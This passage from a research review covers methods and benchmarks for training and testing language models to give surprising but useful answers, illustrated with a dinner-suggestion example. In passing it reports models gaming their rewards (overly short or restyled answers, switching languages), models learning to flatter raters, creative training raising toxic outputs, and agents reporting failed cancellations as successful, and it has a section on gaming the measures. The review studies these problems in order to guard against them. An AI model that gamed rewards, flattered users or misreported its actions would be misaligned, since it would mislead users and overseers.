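| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several. The probabilities made more difference to poems and stories. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, particularly with smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini. Larger models lost less quality, and some improved when they also reasoned step by step first. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact gains are out of date.

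A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It compares Verbalized Sampling with a simple request for every answer in one list, using questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the simple list covered about 90% of the possibilities, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 69%. Much of this gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed. When both instructions were in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, they did about equally well.

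The metaphors for time suggest that a list helps because a model that has already written "river" needs something else for its second item. Some of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested listed several metaphors, although nobody had asked for a list. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in these lists.

But someone who says "surprise me" wants the chatbot to choose one dinner. If it shows the cook all five, she has to choose for herself. If it draws one according to the stated probabilities, it will usually pick the most typical. It would do better to write the list without showing her, remove anything with peanuts, and choose the unusual dish she would probably enjoy most. This makes the answer slower and more expensive, but not by much for a dinner suggestion.

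The stated probabilities needn't be accurate for this to work. A model that writes "0.04" next to a dish hasn't measured how often it would suggest that dish, but the number may still roughly indicate how ordinary the dish is.

### Changing the subject

In longer texts, a model's own earlier words can also make it predictable. Ono Filho let base models write 4,500 tokens from a single opening sentence, with no further instructions. Without intervention, they soon began repeating themselves or producing standard text such as website footers. A penalty on repeated words helped. He then also interrupted the models every few hundred tokens by inserting the start of a new sentence, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name". In one run, a story about a baker counting his loaves gave way to one about an old woman whose cat kept dying and recovering.

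Another language model scored short excerpts of the results from 0 to 10 for surprise and for connection, meaning how well a passage linked distant ideas. Compared with the repetition penalty alone, the interruptions raised surprise scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points and connection scores by 0.7 to 0.9. A paragraph break without a new subject made no detectable difference, and a phrase asking the model to continue the same thread made things worse.

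Ono Filho published the study in August 2026 and revised it in October, after finding that the judge had credited the model with sentences he had inserted himself and had missed a good deal of repetition. He had been rotating the same four interruptions, and the models often responded to a repeated one by copying what they had written after it earlier. The judge was shown only the last 600 tokens, so it counted many of these copies as surprising new turns. To avoid this copying, each interruption needs to be new.

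The surprising passages also did not add up to a surprising story. The texts kept starting over. This makes the method more promising for collecting ideas than for writing something a person would want to read. For example, a chatbot looking for a dinner recipe could jump from soup to Mongolia to things people eat with their hands, as long as it gives the cook only one recipe.

### When the answer has to work

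Telling a model to be creative is riskier when an answer can be wrong. Padmakumar and colleagues found that this only made results worse on their practical problems, which asked how to do something with a few household objects.

In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2025 and earlier an extra instruction to be creative. Every model's creativity score rose in storytelling. Most scores also rose in programming, but the score for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have drawn it away from solutions that worked.

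Even the gains in programming are hard to interpret. The score averages correctness, the variety of the correct programs and "surprise", which He and colleagues define as the model's lack of confidence in its correct answers. An instruction that only made a model less confident would therefore raise its creativity score without making the program any more surprising to the site owner.

Variety has fewer drawbacks when a computer can check the answers. Ono Filho also used interruptions to generate rules for packing items into as few containers as possible. The interruptions produced three to four times as many different working rules, and the failures were easy to discard, but the best rule was no better than before.

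The site owner's assistant can avoid much of this risk by separating the idea from the code. It can first ask for several odd ideas, using as many wild adjectives as it likes, and choose one that fits the owner's limits, such as a drawing of a heron that appears when a visitor types a secret word. Then it can write the code under an ordinary instruction and test that the page still loads.

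## How can a model be trained to surprise people well?

Prompts can only draw on habits that a model already has. Developers can try to change those habits in post-training by rewarding surprising answers, but rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to give it again, and the more often the model gives it, the less surprising it becomes. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox.

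Suppose a chatbot suggests a Georgian stew to one cook in a hundred, and the people who rate its answers love the idea. Training on those ratings might make it suggest the stew to one cook in three, which would only replace one habit with another.

### Why rewards narrow a model's answers

This narrowing would happen even if raters had no typicality bias. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that if a stew and a risotto earn the same reward, a model that always suggests the stew scores as well as one that alternates, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep suggesting both.

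The usual penalty for moving away from the base model helps, but if its weight is small, slight differences in reward still have large effects. If the stew's reward is 0.2 higher than the risotto's and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of stew over risotto by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7. With a weight of 0.05, it multiplies them by about 55, so the risotto nearly disappears even though it is almost as good.

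### Rewarding rare and distinct answers

A common training method uses pairs of answers, making the model more likely to give one and less likely to give the other. Normally, the pair consists of the answers with the highest and lowest quality scores. Diverse Preference Optimization, a method by Lanchantin and colleagues, instead pairs the rarest answer near the top with the most common answer near the bottom. For example, if dinners score from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, any dinner that scores at least 7 can be the good example. The method would choose a rare stew with a score of 8 over a common lasagne with a 9. The bad example might be instant noodles, which the chatbot often suggests and which score only 2.

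One test of the new method asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. After ordinary training on pairs, an average of 8.5% of the names, cities and occupations in 10,000 answers were distinct. With the new method, the average was 54.1%, and quality was about the same. But the model was trained and tested on a single prompt, so this result is weak evidence about other requests.

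In a harder task, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title, using 1,000 titles that were not in the training data. At a threshold of 30%, the new method gave 74.6% more variety than ordinary training, with 6.4% lower quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the ordinarily trained model put "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists, while the new model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared five times. When the original Llama turned the lists into full stories, the new method's advantage fell to about 15% more distinct words.

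*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a training method that rewards differences in meaning as well as quality. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups the ones that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by its distinctness, which is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it in meaning.

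This partly counteracts the paradox, because a dish scores lower as it becomes more common. If only one of eight dinners is a stew, its distinctness is 1. If five are stews, each differs from only three of the other seven, so its distinctness is 0.43. But the comparison covers only eight answers at a time. A chatbot that chose evenly among 24 dishes would have an average distinctness of 0.96, even if every cook in the country got suggestions from the same 24.

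Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, and had GPT-4o judge quality on another benchmark.

| Further training | 8B model: distinct answers | 8B model: quality win rate | 70B model: distinct answers | 70B model: quality win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
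| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly kept the smaller model from losing variety, while the larger model became noticeably more varied than it was at the start.

Judging distinctness by meaning was important. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, models often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

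### Learning from creative writing

Another approach is to give the model creative examples to learn from. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, gathered more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 creativity tests, with ratings. From these they made 42,058 pairs of English answers, each with a more creative and a less creative answer to the same prompt. A pair counts for more in training if its better answer scores well on four measures:

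weight = λ_n · novelty + λ_d · diversity + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

The developer chooses the four λs. Surprise here means how improbable the answer is according to another language model. The method doesn't reward random letters, because it scores only answers that people wrote and raters preferred.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in this way. The new models' writing was more novel, diverse and surprising than GPT-4o's, but the researchers measured this with the same formulas they had used in training. Better evidence comes from 320 comparisons by people who didn't know that a machine had written the texts. They judged the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to be more creative than every model it was compared with. A version also trained for quality did slightly worse. All the comparisons came from four sentence-completion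 prompts, so it isn't clear how widely the result applies.

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, got their creative examples from base models, whose writing is more varied than that of post-trained models. They used software that combines the two, letting the base model write where the next word is most uncertain. They put markers around the base model's passages and trained post-trained models on 12,000 of these texts. The resulting models insert the markers themselves, so they choose where in a story to write more freely.

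For a story about being the only person who remembers yesterday, three samples from the ordinary Llama all opened with "I woke up to an eerie silence". Three from the new model each opened differently. Annotators compared stories for 50 prompts and judged the new model's more creative in 70.3% of cases. However, a cook who asks for a surprising pasta dish still wants pasta, and relevance to the prompt fell in all five models on which Sahu and colleagues tested the method. Llama's score dropped from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

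### Why multiply the scores?

Multiplying scores, as Yang and Tuzhilin do, penalizes a low score more than adding them would, even when no score is zero. Suppose a lasagne scores 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for deviation, and a stew scores 0.6 for both. Multiplying gives the lasagne 0.09 and the stew 0.36, four times as much. Adding gives them 1.0 and 1.2, so the stew's score is only 20% higher.

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them can also change which answer wins. A perfect lasagne with a small twist might score 1.0 for quality and 0.25 for deviation. Its sum of 1.25 is higher than the stew's, but its product is only 0.25. Multiplication favours an answer that does reasonably well on everything, which is what someone who asks for a good surprise wants.

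In practice, the difference may be small. When Li and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and added them instead, the smaller model's win rate fell from 55.2% to 53.2%, and the number of distinct answers it gave fell from 5.49 to 5.23. The two versions scored about the same on another quality benchmark.

### Rewarding the advice instead of the answer

Albalak and colleagues try to avoid the paradox by dividing the work between two models, a method they call creative priming. A priming model reads the request and writes a few sentences of advice, called a primer. A response model then uses the primer to answer the request. Training changes only the priming model, so it never directly reinforces any particular answer.

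In one example, the user asked for the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. Without a primer, the response model described a shimmering sky and floating platforms. With a primer that included instructions to focus on one object that shouldn't exist in that era and to make the contradiction specific, it described an obsidian tablet with glowing strands of metal in its cracks.

Both models were copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The training data were 21,075 open-ended prompts from real conversations, which the researchers hadn't selected for asking to be surprised. For each prompt, the priming model wrote eight primers and the response model answered each one eight times. The reward for a primer is the product of six parts, each between 0 and 1:

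reward = C · D_within · D_between · J · P_within · P_between

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| C | Quality times deviation from ordinary answers, averaged over the primer's eight answers |
| D_within | How much those eight answers differ from one another |
| D_between | How much they differ from the answers to other primers for the same request |
| J | Another model's rating of the primer |
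| P_within | How much the primer differs from the others for the same request |
| P_between | How much it differs from primers for other requests |

The last part discourages the priming model from giving everyone the same advice, such as "question your assumptions". The rating J is the average of five scores, which measure how specific the primer is, how focused it is, whether it guides thinking, whether it concerns substance instead of style, and whether it stays faithful to the request.

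To test the method, Albalak and colleagues collected 64 answers to each of 100 prompts. They kept the answers that were good enough by the untrained model's standard and far enough from everything that model had written. Then they grouped these answers by meaning and counted the groups. They compared priming with DARLING and with Diversified GRPO, which multiplies quality by the average distance between answers. All three methods also rewarded deviation.

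| Method | Quality (0–100) | Distinct answers | Good, novel and distinct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.5 | 18.1 | – | 261 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 23 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 410 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 141 |

Priming was the best of the three at producing answers that were good, novel and distinct, though it lost almost five points of quality. Some of the other methods' novelty seems to have been stylistic, judging by the lengths of their answers. When asked to name a UFC fighter, the model trained with Diversified GRPO gave a name and a nickname, while the DARLING model wrote a formatted essay about the same man. With priming, the response model chose a different fighter.

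The advice itself isn't enough. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the primers, only 4.5 answers per prompt were good, novel and distinct.

The trained priming model also worked with four larger models that it wasn't trained with. It raised the number of distinct answers out of 64 from 2.8 to 28.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 5.5 to 32.3 for GPT-5.4. Quality scores rose for all four models, but the judge's score includes a mark for surprise, so part of the rise may reflect the surprise that the primers added.

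Priming also combines well with Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 10.1 good, novel and distinct answers with Verbalized Sampling alone, 16.8 with priming alone and 32.3 with both.

### Does priming escape the paradox?

If directly rewarding answers limits creativity, rewarding more of them should eventually stop helping. Albalak and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of answers per prompt in Diversified GRPO from 8 to 64. Deviation kept rising, but quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers fell to 24.5. The combined creativity scores were best at 32 answers and never matched those achieved with priming.

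This fits the paradox, but the model may instead have become better at exploiting flaws in the reward because it had more answers to learn from. With 8 answers, it was already writing only 23 tokens on average, and its answers differed from ordinary ones partly because they were so short, which suggests that it was exploiting the reward even then.

Primers can also become repetitive, because training makes a successful primer more likely, just as it would a successful answer. The two parts of the reward that compare primers are meant to keep them varied. If the priming model still learned to favour advice such as "choose a dish that people eat with their hands", a cook would eventually notice that the suggestions were alike.

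The reward also measures deviation from eight answers per prompt that the researchers collected before training. A stew that differs greatly from those answers therefore counts as novel no matter how often the model has already suggested it. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing each answer with everything the model has produced so far, as novelty search does with its archive. They kept the set fixed to compare the methods fairly.

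### What the rewards leave out

None of these five methods rewards a model for winning the approval of the person who made the request. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides this kind of training into producing answers, judging them and turning the judgements into a training signal. It places Diverse Preference Optimization and Creative Preference Optimization in the first stage. The user's approval belongs in the second, where developers increasingly rely on AI judges. These judges are a poor substitute for the user because they tend to favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first and answers from their own model family.

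The methods also do little to keep answers within the user's limits. In the task about random people, Lanchantin and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong format, however varied they were. But in the five-word task, they noticed that their quality score didn't penalise lists of the wrong length, so they set the scores for those lists to zero when testing. A quality score that fails to penalise an extra word can probably also fail to penalise a suggestion containing peanuts for a user who is allergic to them.

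Creative priming at least scores primers on faithfulness to the request, but it averages that score with four others, so a primer that got 0 for faithfulness and 100 on the rest would still have a rating of 0.8. As another safeguard, the response model is instructed to put the request first if the primer conflicts with it.

None of these methods teaches a model to be surprising only when someone asks. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The user hadn't asked for variety, and every answer included a long explanation despite the request for none. CreativeInstruct chooses where in a text to be more creative, but not based on whether the user wants a surprise.

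Priming would be the easiest method to limit to users who ask for a surprise. It doesn't change the response model, so a developer could skip the primer when a cook wants an ordinary lasagne recipe. The system would still have to recognise a request for surprise, which Albalak and colleagues didn't test.

### A proposal for training on the request

A developer could address all three gaps by changing the training examples, the reward and the people who rate the answers. None of the five studies tested this proposal.

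Some pairs of training examples would differ only in whether the user asks for a surprise. For example, one cook writes "What should I cook tonight?" and another with the same notes adds "Surprise me." Other pairs would differ in a limit, such as whether mushrooms are fine tonight. The examples should also include requests that use the word "surprise" without asking for one, such as "help me plan a surprise party" or "I don't want any surprises on the bill". Otherwise, the model might learn to react to the word instead of the request.

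The reward for an answer could be

reward = G · A · U^s

where A is the approval of the person who asked and U is how unexpected the answer was to them, both from 0 to 1. The exponent s is 1 if they asked for a surprise and 0 if they didn't, in which case U^s is 1 and has no effect. G is a gate. It is 1 if the answer respects every firm limit and 0 if it breaks one.

With made-up scores for a cook who is allergic to peanuts, the rewards would be:

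| Dinner | G | A | U | Reward if she asked for a surprise | Reward if she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Georgian stew | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Satay | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the gate, satay would earn a reward of 0.56 and beat the stew. The gate should cover only firm limits, such as allergies, a budget or a promise not to touch the checkout page. A dislike of mushrooms can lower A instead.

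The developer should check the gate carefully, because models tend to learn to exploit its weaknesses during training. If a program looks only for the word "peanut", a model may learn to write "groundnut", which means the same thing. A gate can also be too strict for the model to learn from. If all eight answers to a prompt break a limit, they all get a reward of zero, so training can't favor one over another. The developer should therefore begin with a model that usually respects limits.

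The people who ask for a surprise should also rate it. The cook could write down the dishes she expects before she sees the suggestion, which would help measure U. The best time to record her approval is after she has eaten the dinner.

An agent would have to train in a simulation, since nobody can send a traveller on eight weekend trips to see which she prefers. The gate could check every simulated payment and message against what she had allowed. Her approval would be harder to simulate, so the developer would still need travellers to rate some real trips.

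### What could go wrong

The proposal would take a lot of human work. Creative priming produces 64 answers to each of its 21,075 prompts, or about 1.35 million answers in one pass through the data. At one minute each, rating them would take about 22,500 hours, or 11 years of full-time work for one person. The developer would have to collect far fewer ratings and train a reward model to predict the rest. Its predictions would again be a substitute for the cook's approval, but at least they would be based on ratings from people who had asked for a surprise.

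One cook can't rate eight dinners for surprise, because after a few odd ones she will expect another. Each person should rate only one or two, which requires more people. A developer who can't afford this could start by using primers only on request and checking finished answers against the user's limits.

People who ask for a surprise may still prefer something familiar. The formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rice porridge deserves 0.6 for approval and 0.7 for unexpectedness, so its reward should be 0.42. If the cook's taste for the familiar lowers her approval to 0.45, the reward falls to about 0.32, below the stew's 0.36. Over many ratings, the model would learn to offer mild surprises.

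A model trained to surprise people might also learn to shock them. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their creative models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers even when the prompt didn't ask for them, perhaps partly because their data included tests of malevolent creativity. Removing such examples would help, but a disgusting or cruel answer can still be very unexpected, and no check catches every kind. Training on the user's approval should discourage most of these answers, though someone testing a chatbot with friends may enjoy a cruel joke that its target wouldn't.

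Flattery is harder to catch because people like it. A chatbot could tell the cook that only someone with her adventurous palate would appreciate the stew, and she might rate the same recipe more highly. To check, the developer could show some people the recipe without the chatbot's remarks. If people rate the stew highly only when it comes with a compliment, the model has learned to flatter them instead of choosing better recipes.

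## How can one test whether a model surprised people as they wished?

A developer who has trained a chatbot to surprise people needs to know whether they like its suggestions or merely find them odd. Current tests measure variety, surprise or obedience to rules, usually without asking the person who wanted the surprise.

### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind several of the training results above, measures variety. It has 1,100 prompts that a group of people would answer in many different ways. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

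A model answers each prompt ten times in separate conversations, and a classifier groups the answers that are roughly equivalent. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. The number of groups is the model's distinct score.

A utility score combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has a probability p of asking for another, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. For k answers,

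utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ_i p^(i−1) · n_i · u_i

where u_i is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and n_i is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Suppose a chatbot suggests a lasagne worth 8, the same lasagne in other words, and then a stew worth 7. Its utility is (0.2 / 0.488) × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 7), or about 5.1. If it had suggested the lasagne three times, it would have scored 3.3.

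In the original results, from early 2025, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. The tiny Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct answers, but its utility score was 2.81, lower than GPT-4o's 3.27. Telling a model to be "a producer of unique answers" helped only slightly. When three leading models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as those of eight of the researchers, who answered the same prompts.

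Newer models can be just as repetitive. When Albalak and colleagues tested models without priming, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged only 2.8 distinct answers out of 64, and GPT-5-nano averaged 6.0. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are a little out of date.

Scores from different sources are not always comparable. The NoveltyBench website lists exactly one more distinct answer for every model than the paper does. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* describes a December 2025 rerun of GPT-4o mini that produced 2.62 distinct answers, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website, so the paper's figures are probably the right ones. The same rerun gave a utility of 3.55 instead of 3.11 because it used a different model to judge quality.

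The benchmark measures very little when someone asks to be surprised only once. With a single answer, the distinct score is always 1 and the utility is just the answer's quality, so suggesting lasagne first doesn't lower a chatbot's score. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't study how much variety users want. Someone who asks for the best car may prefer the same answer every time.

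### Scoring a single surprise

The cheapest way to score one answer is to use a model's own surprisal. Peng and Mao (2025), in *E.A.R.T.H*, did this for advertising slogans written by Llama 2-7B-Chat. They had the same model calculate the average surprisal of each slogan's tokens, then ranked the slogans by

score = 0.4 · novelty + 0.4 · surprise + 0.2 · relevance

Unlike the other two measures, surprisal has no upper limit, so a string of random letters could outrank every sensible slogan. The score also reflects the model's expectations rather than the reader's. A dish from Oaxaca may score low because the model can easily predict it, even if it is new to a cook in Leeds.

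People can rate surprise instead. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared creative uses that 42 students and GPT-3, an early language model, came up with for a book, a fork and a tin can. Two trained judges, who didn't know which ideas came from GPT-3, rated each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise. They rated the students' ideas slightly more surprising but less useful than GPT-3's. In both groups, the more original ideas tended to be less useful, with correlations of −0.56 and −0.61, so a test that rewards originality alone will tend to favour less useful ideas.

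The judges rated surprise and usefulness separately. An idea could be highly surprising but useless, so a tester who wants good surprises has to look at both ratings.

Albalak and colleagues build a similar condition into the surprise score itself, which runs from 0 to 100. An answer gets the highest marks only if it fully answers the request and also reframes the problem or offers an insight the user "didn't know they wanted". A wonderful soup recipe would score badly if the cook had asked for a surprising pasta dish. Of the three approaches, this one is closest to what "surprise me" means.

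However, surprise is only one of at least seven marks in their quality score, which also includes clarity and conciseness. Asked for a dad joke, one model told the one about the scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". The judge gave it 83 for quality, though it is among the best-known dad jokes in English. Another model told the same joke in the same words and got 81.

### Do the judges agree?

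The two human judges in the tin-can study agreed fairly well. Stevenson and colleagues measured their agreement on about a tenth of the answers using the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for surprise, and 0.79 after they removed invalid and incomplete answers. But the judges had trained on the same instructions, so their agreement shows that people can apply a scale consistently, not that they can predict what will surprise a particular cook.

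Model judges can be much less steady. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, had six models judge the novelty of research ideas and compared the verdicts with those of expert reviewers. In some tests, the researchers told the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. The hint didn't reveal which was which, but it could change a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs. It shifted accuracy by over 50 percentage points and occasionally pushed it below chance.

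None of the wordings tested suited every judge. When some of the ideas came from a model, removing a warning against trivial contributions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little. This evidence is indirect, because judging research requires knowing the literature, while judging whether a dinner idea would surprise a cook requires knowing the cook, which may be harder.

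Judges of creative writing also disagree about variety. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge of diversity and agreed least with the rest of the panel. NoveltyBench's classifier makes errors too. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, but on 71% according to the appendix.

Other automatic measures can give high scores to new wording even when the ideas are not new. *GENIE* (2026) reports that existing measures of creativity, diversity and novelty either pick up irrelevant properties of a text or change when someone paraphrases it. It instead proposes asking specific questions about each text and comparing the answers with those for a stated set of other texts. For dinners, the questions could cover the cuisine, the main ingredient and the cooking method, so rewording a suggestion of lasagne would not make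 it count as a new idea.

### Asking the user

Users can also report their own surprise. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) presents a questionnaire for people who have just browsed recommendations. It turns the earlier account of serendipity as fortuitous, refreshing and enriching into short statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers had mostly used a questionnaire called ResQue, which has no question about serendipity and measures novelty instead.

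Binst and Smets tested the wording of the statements on 27 people, who used services such as Instagram and Spotify and then thought aloud while answering. The researchers revised the statements after every nine interviews. For example, one woman took "outside my typical preferences" to mean things she would rather not see, so they changed it to "different from my typical preferences".

People generally understood "surprising" and "unexpected" as the researchers intended, and often treated them as synonyms. But one woman said that a hotel she follows always posts surprising pictures, which no longer surprise her but are sometimes unexpected. A Spotify user struggled with a statement about finding only what he expected, because he expects Spotify to play him things he doesn't know. A cook who has just typed "surprise me" could have the same difficulty.

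People also judged surprise against different standards. Most compared what they saw with what the platform usually showed them, but others compared it with how the world usually works. One woman, for example, was surprised by a video of a dog standing in front of a car while everyone else crossed the road. A test should therefore state the standard, for instance by asking "How surprising was this dish, compared with what you thought the chatbot would suggest?"

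The interviews show that people understand the statements, but not whether a high score predicts anything, such as whether someone will use the service again. The statements would also need some changes for requested surprises, because it is hard to say whether a cook who asked for something unexpected was "specifically looking for" the stew she got.

### Checking the rules

A surprise should also respect the user's limits and the rules of the system. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI released in March to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. To pass one of these prompts, the assistant must write a single haiku when a user asks for three, because the developer has told it to reply with only one no matter what.

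GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The median is the final grade, and only a 6 or 7 counts as following the rules.

| Model | Answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that does the grading also got the highest score, so the small differences near the top may partly reflect the bias of model judges towards models from their own family. OpenAI's researchers checked the grading instructions against human labels, which reduces this risk. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice.

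The public prompts cover only text. OpenAI tests its agents' behaviour internally and hasn't released those cases, so outsiders can't use this test to check whether the traveller's agent would keep to her budget. Liu's booking test covers budgets, but each task has only one correct booking, which leaves no room for a surprise.

### A test that starts with the request

None of these tests asks the person who requested a surprise whether they approve of the result. The serendipity questionnaire comes closest, since users fill it in themselves, but they were browsing a feed and hadn't asked for anything in particular. A better test could have five steps, though none of the researchers above has tried it:

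1. The cook lists her firm limits, such as allergies and a budget, and then the five dinners she thinks the chatbot is most likely to suggest. The chatbot sees the limits but not the predictions.
2. She asks what to cook tonight. Two-thirds of the participants, chosen at random, add "Surprise me."
3. After reading the suggestion, she says whether it was practically the same as one of her predictions. She rates how surprising it was from 1 to 5 and says whether she is glad to have received it.
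4. Someone who doesn't know which chatbot wrote the suggestion checks it against her limits. If an agent is acting for her, a program also compares every payment, message and changed file with what she allowed.
5. A week later, she says whether she cooked the dish and whether she is still glad of the suggestion.

The people who make the ordinary request are a control group. If the chatbot gives them smoked miso too, it hasn't learned to wait until someone asks for a surprise. But people who add "Surprise me" have different expectations, so the same dish might surprise the two groups by different amounts. To separate the chatbot's contribution from the effect of asking, the software could delete "Surprise me" from half of the requests that include it before passing them to the chatbot. Those cooks would expect a surprise but get an answer to the ordinary request. The researchers should warn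 everyone beforehand that this might happen.

Writing down predictions may change how people react, so some participants should not write any. The last question should come after a delay because first impressions can be too favourable. In Li and Buechel's study, people rated mystery boxes more highly before opening them than afterwards. The traveller should rate her trip when she learns the destination, when she gets home and a week later. The site owner can speak only for himself about a hidden game, so the test should ask his visitors separately.

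Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 people who asked for a surprise. The results below are made up.

| People out of 100 | Cautious chatbot | Wild chatbot | Considerate chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were surprised (4 or 5) | 15 | 90 | 65 |
| Approved at once | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| Approved a week later | 85 | 40 | 72 |
| Had a limit broken or an unapproved side effect | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Were surprised, approved both times and had no such problem | 12 | 30 | 52 |

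The wild chatbot surprises the most people, but the considerate one gives far more people what they asked for. The cautious one has the highest approval because people like lasagne. The last row has to be calculated from individual answers, since averages can't show whether the people who were surprised are the ones who approved. A developer shouldn't release the wild chatbot while it breaks limits this often, whatever its other results.

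With 100 people per chatbot, the 22-point gap between the wild chatbot and the considerate one has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 20 people each, the margin would be about 30 points, too wide to tell them apart. Detecting broken limits takes a much larger test, because a chatbot that breaks a limit in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of breaking none in 100. The developer can add thousands of invented cooks with stated allergies and check the chatbot's suggestions to them for forbidden ingredients, since nobody has to taste the dishes.

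### Gaming the measures

A model can raise its distinct score by giving bad answers, as long as they are bad in different ways. Llama 3.2-1B's results seem to fit this pattern. A model could also learn to make small changes that the classifier wrongly labels as new ideas. Since the prompts in NoveltyBench and Model Spec Evals are public, a developer could train a model on good answers to them. Testers should keep some prompts unpublished and replace them regularly.

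Gibberish raises surprisal, and changes in style can raise measures based on distance. Albalak and colleagues compared how often each model used common words such as "the" and "of", which reflect style more than content. The model trained with DARLING differed most from the original model. It used lists in 86% of its answers, up from 43%, so some of its apparent originality was formatting. A tester can reduce this effect by removing the formatting and comparing only the ideas.

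Praise within an answer, such as "most people would never think of this", might also influence a judge. Sternlicht and colleagues changed the judges' instructions, not the ideas, so their study doesn't show that such praise works. But if a hint in the instructions can change a judge's verdict, a hint in the answer may well do the same. Human raters could be influenced too.

The proposed test has several weaknesses. A chatbot that could see the cook's predictions could pass just by avoiding them. A participant who carelessly predicts five absurd dinners will make lasagne look like a surprise, so the researchers could pay a small bonus for each correct prediction. Flattery can raise immediate approval, and some of the effect may last a week. People who disliked their dinner may also ignore the follow-up. If 80 of 100 people reply and 60 of them approve, the approval rate is 75% among those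 who replied and 60% among all participants, and the report should give both.

A chatbot that suggests toast every night will break very few limits, and an agent that books nothing has no side effects, but neither would do well in the last row of the table because they don't surprise anyone. An agent could also avoid mistakes by asking the traveller to approve every step, so the test should count its questions. The test should get its record of the agent's actions from the bank and the email service, since agents sometimes report failed cancellations as successful.

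If the main result is how much more surprising the answers become when people ask for a surprise, a developer can cheat even with a control group, by making the ordinary answers duller. The cooks who only wanted to know what to have for dinner would notice, so their approval should appear next to that result.
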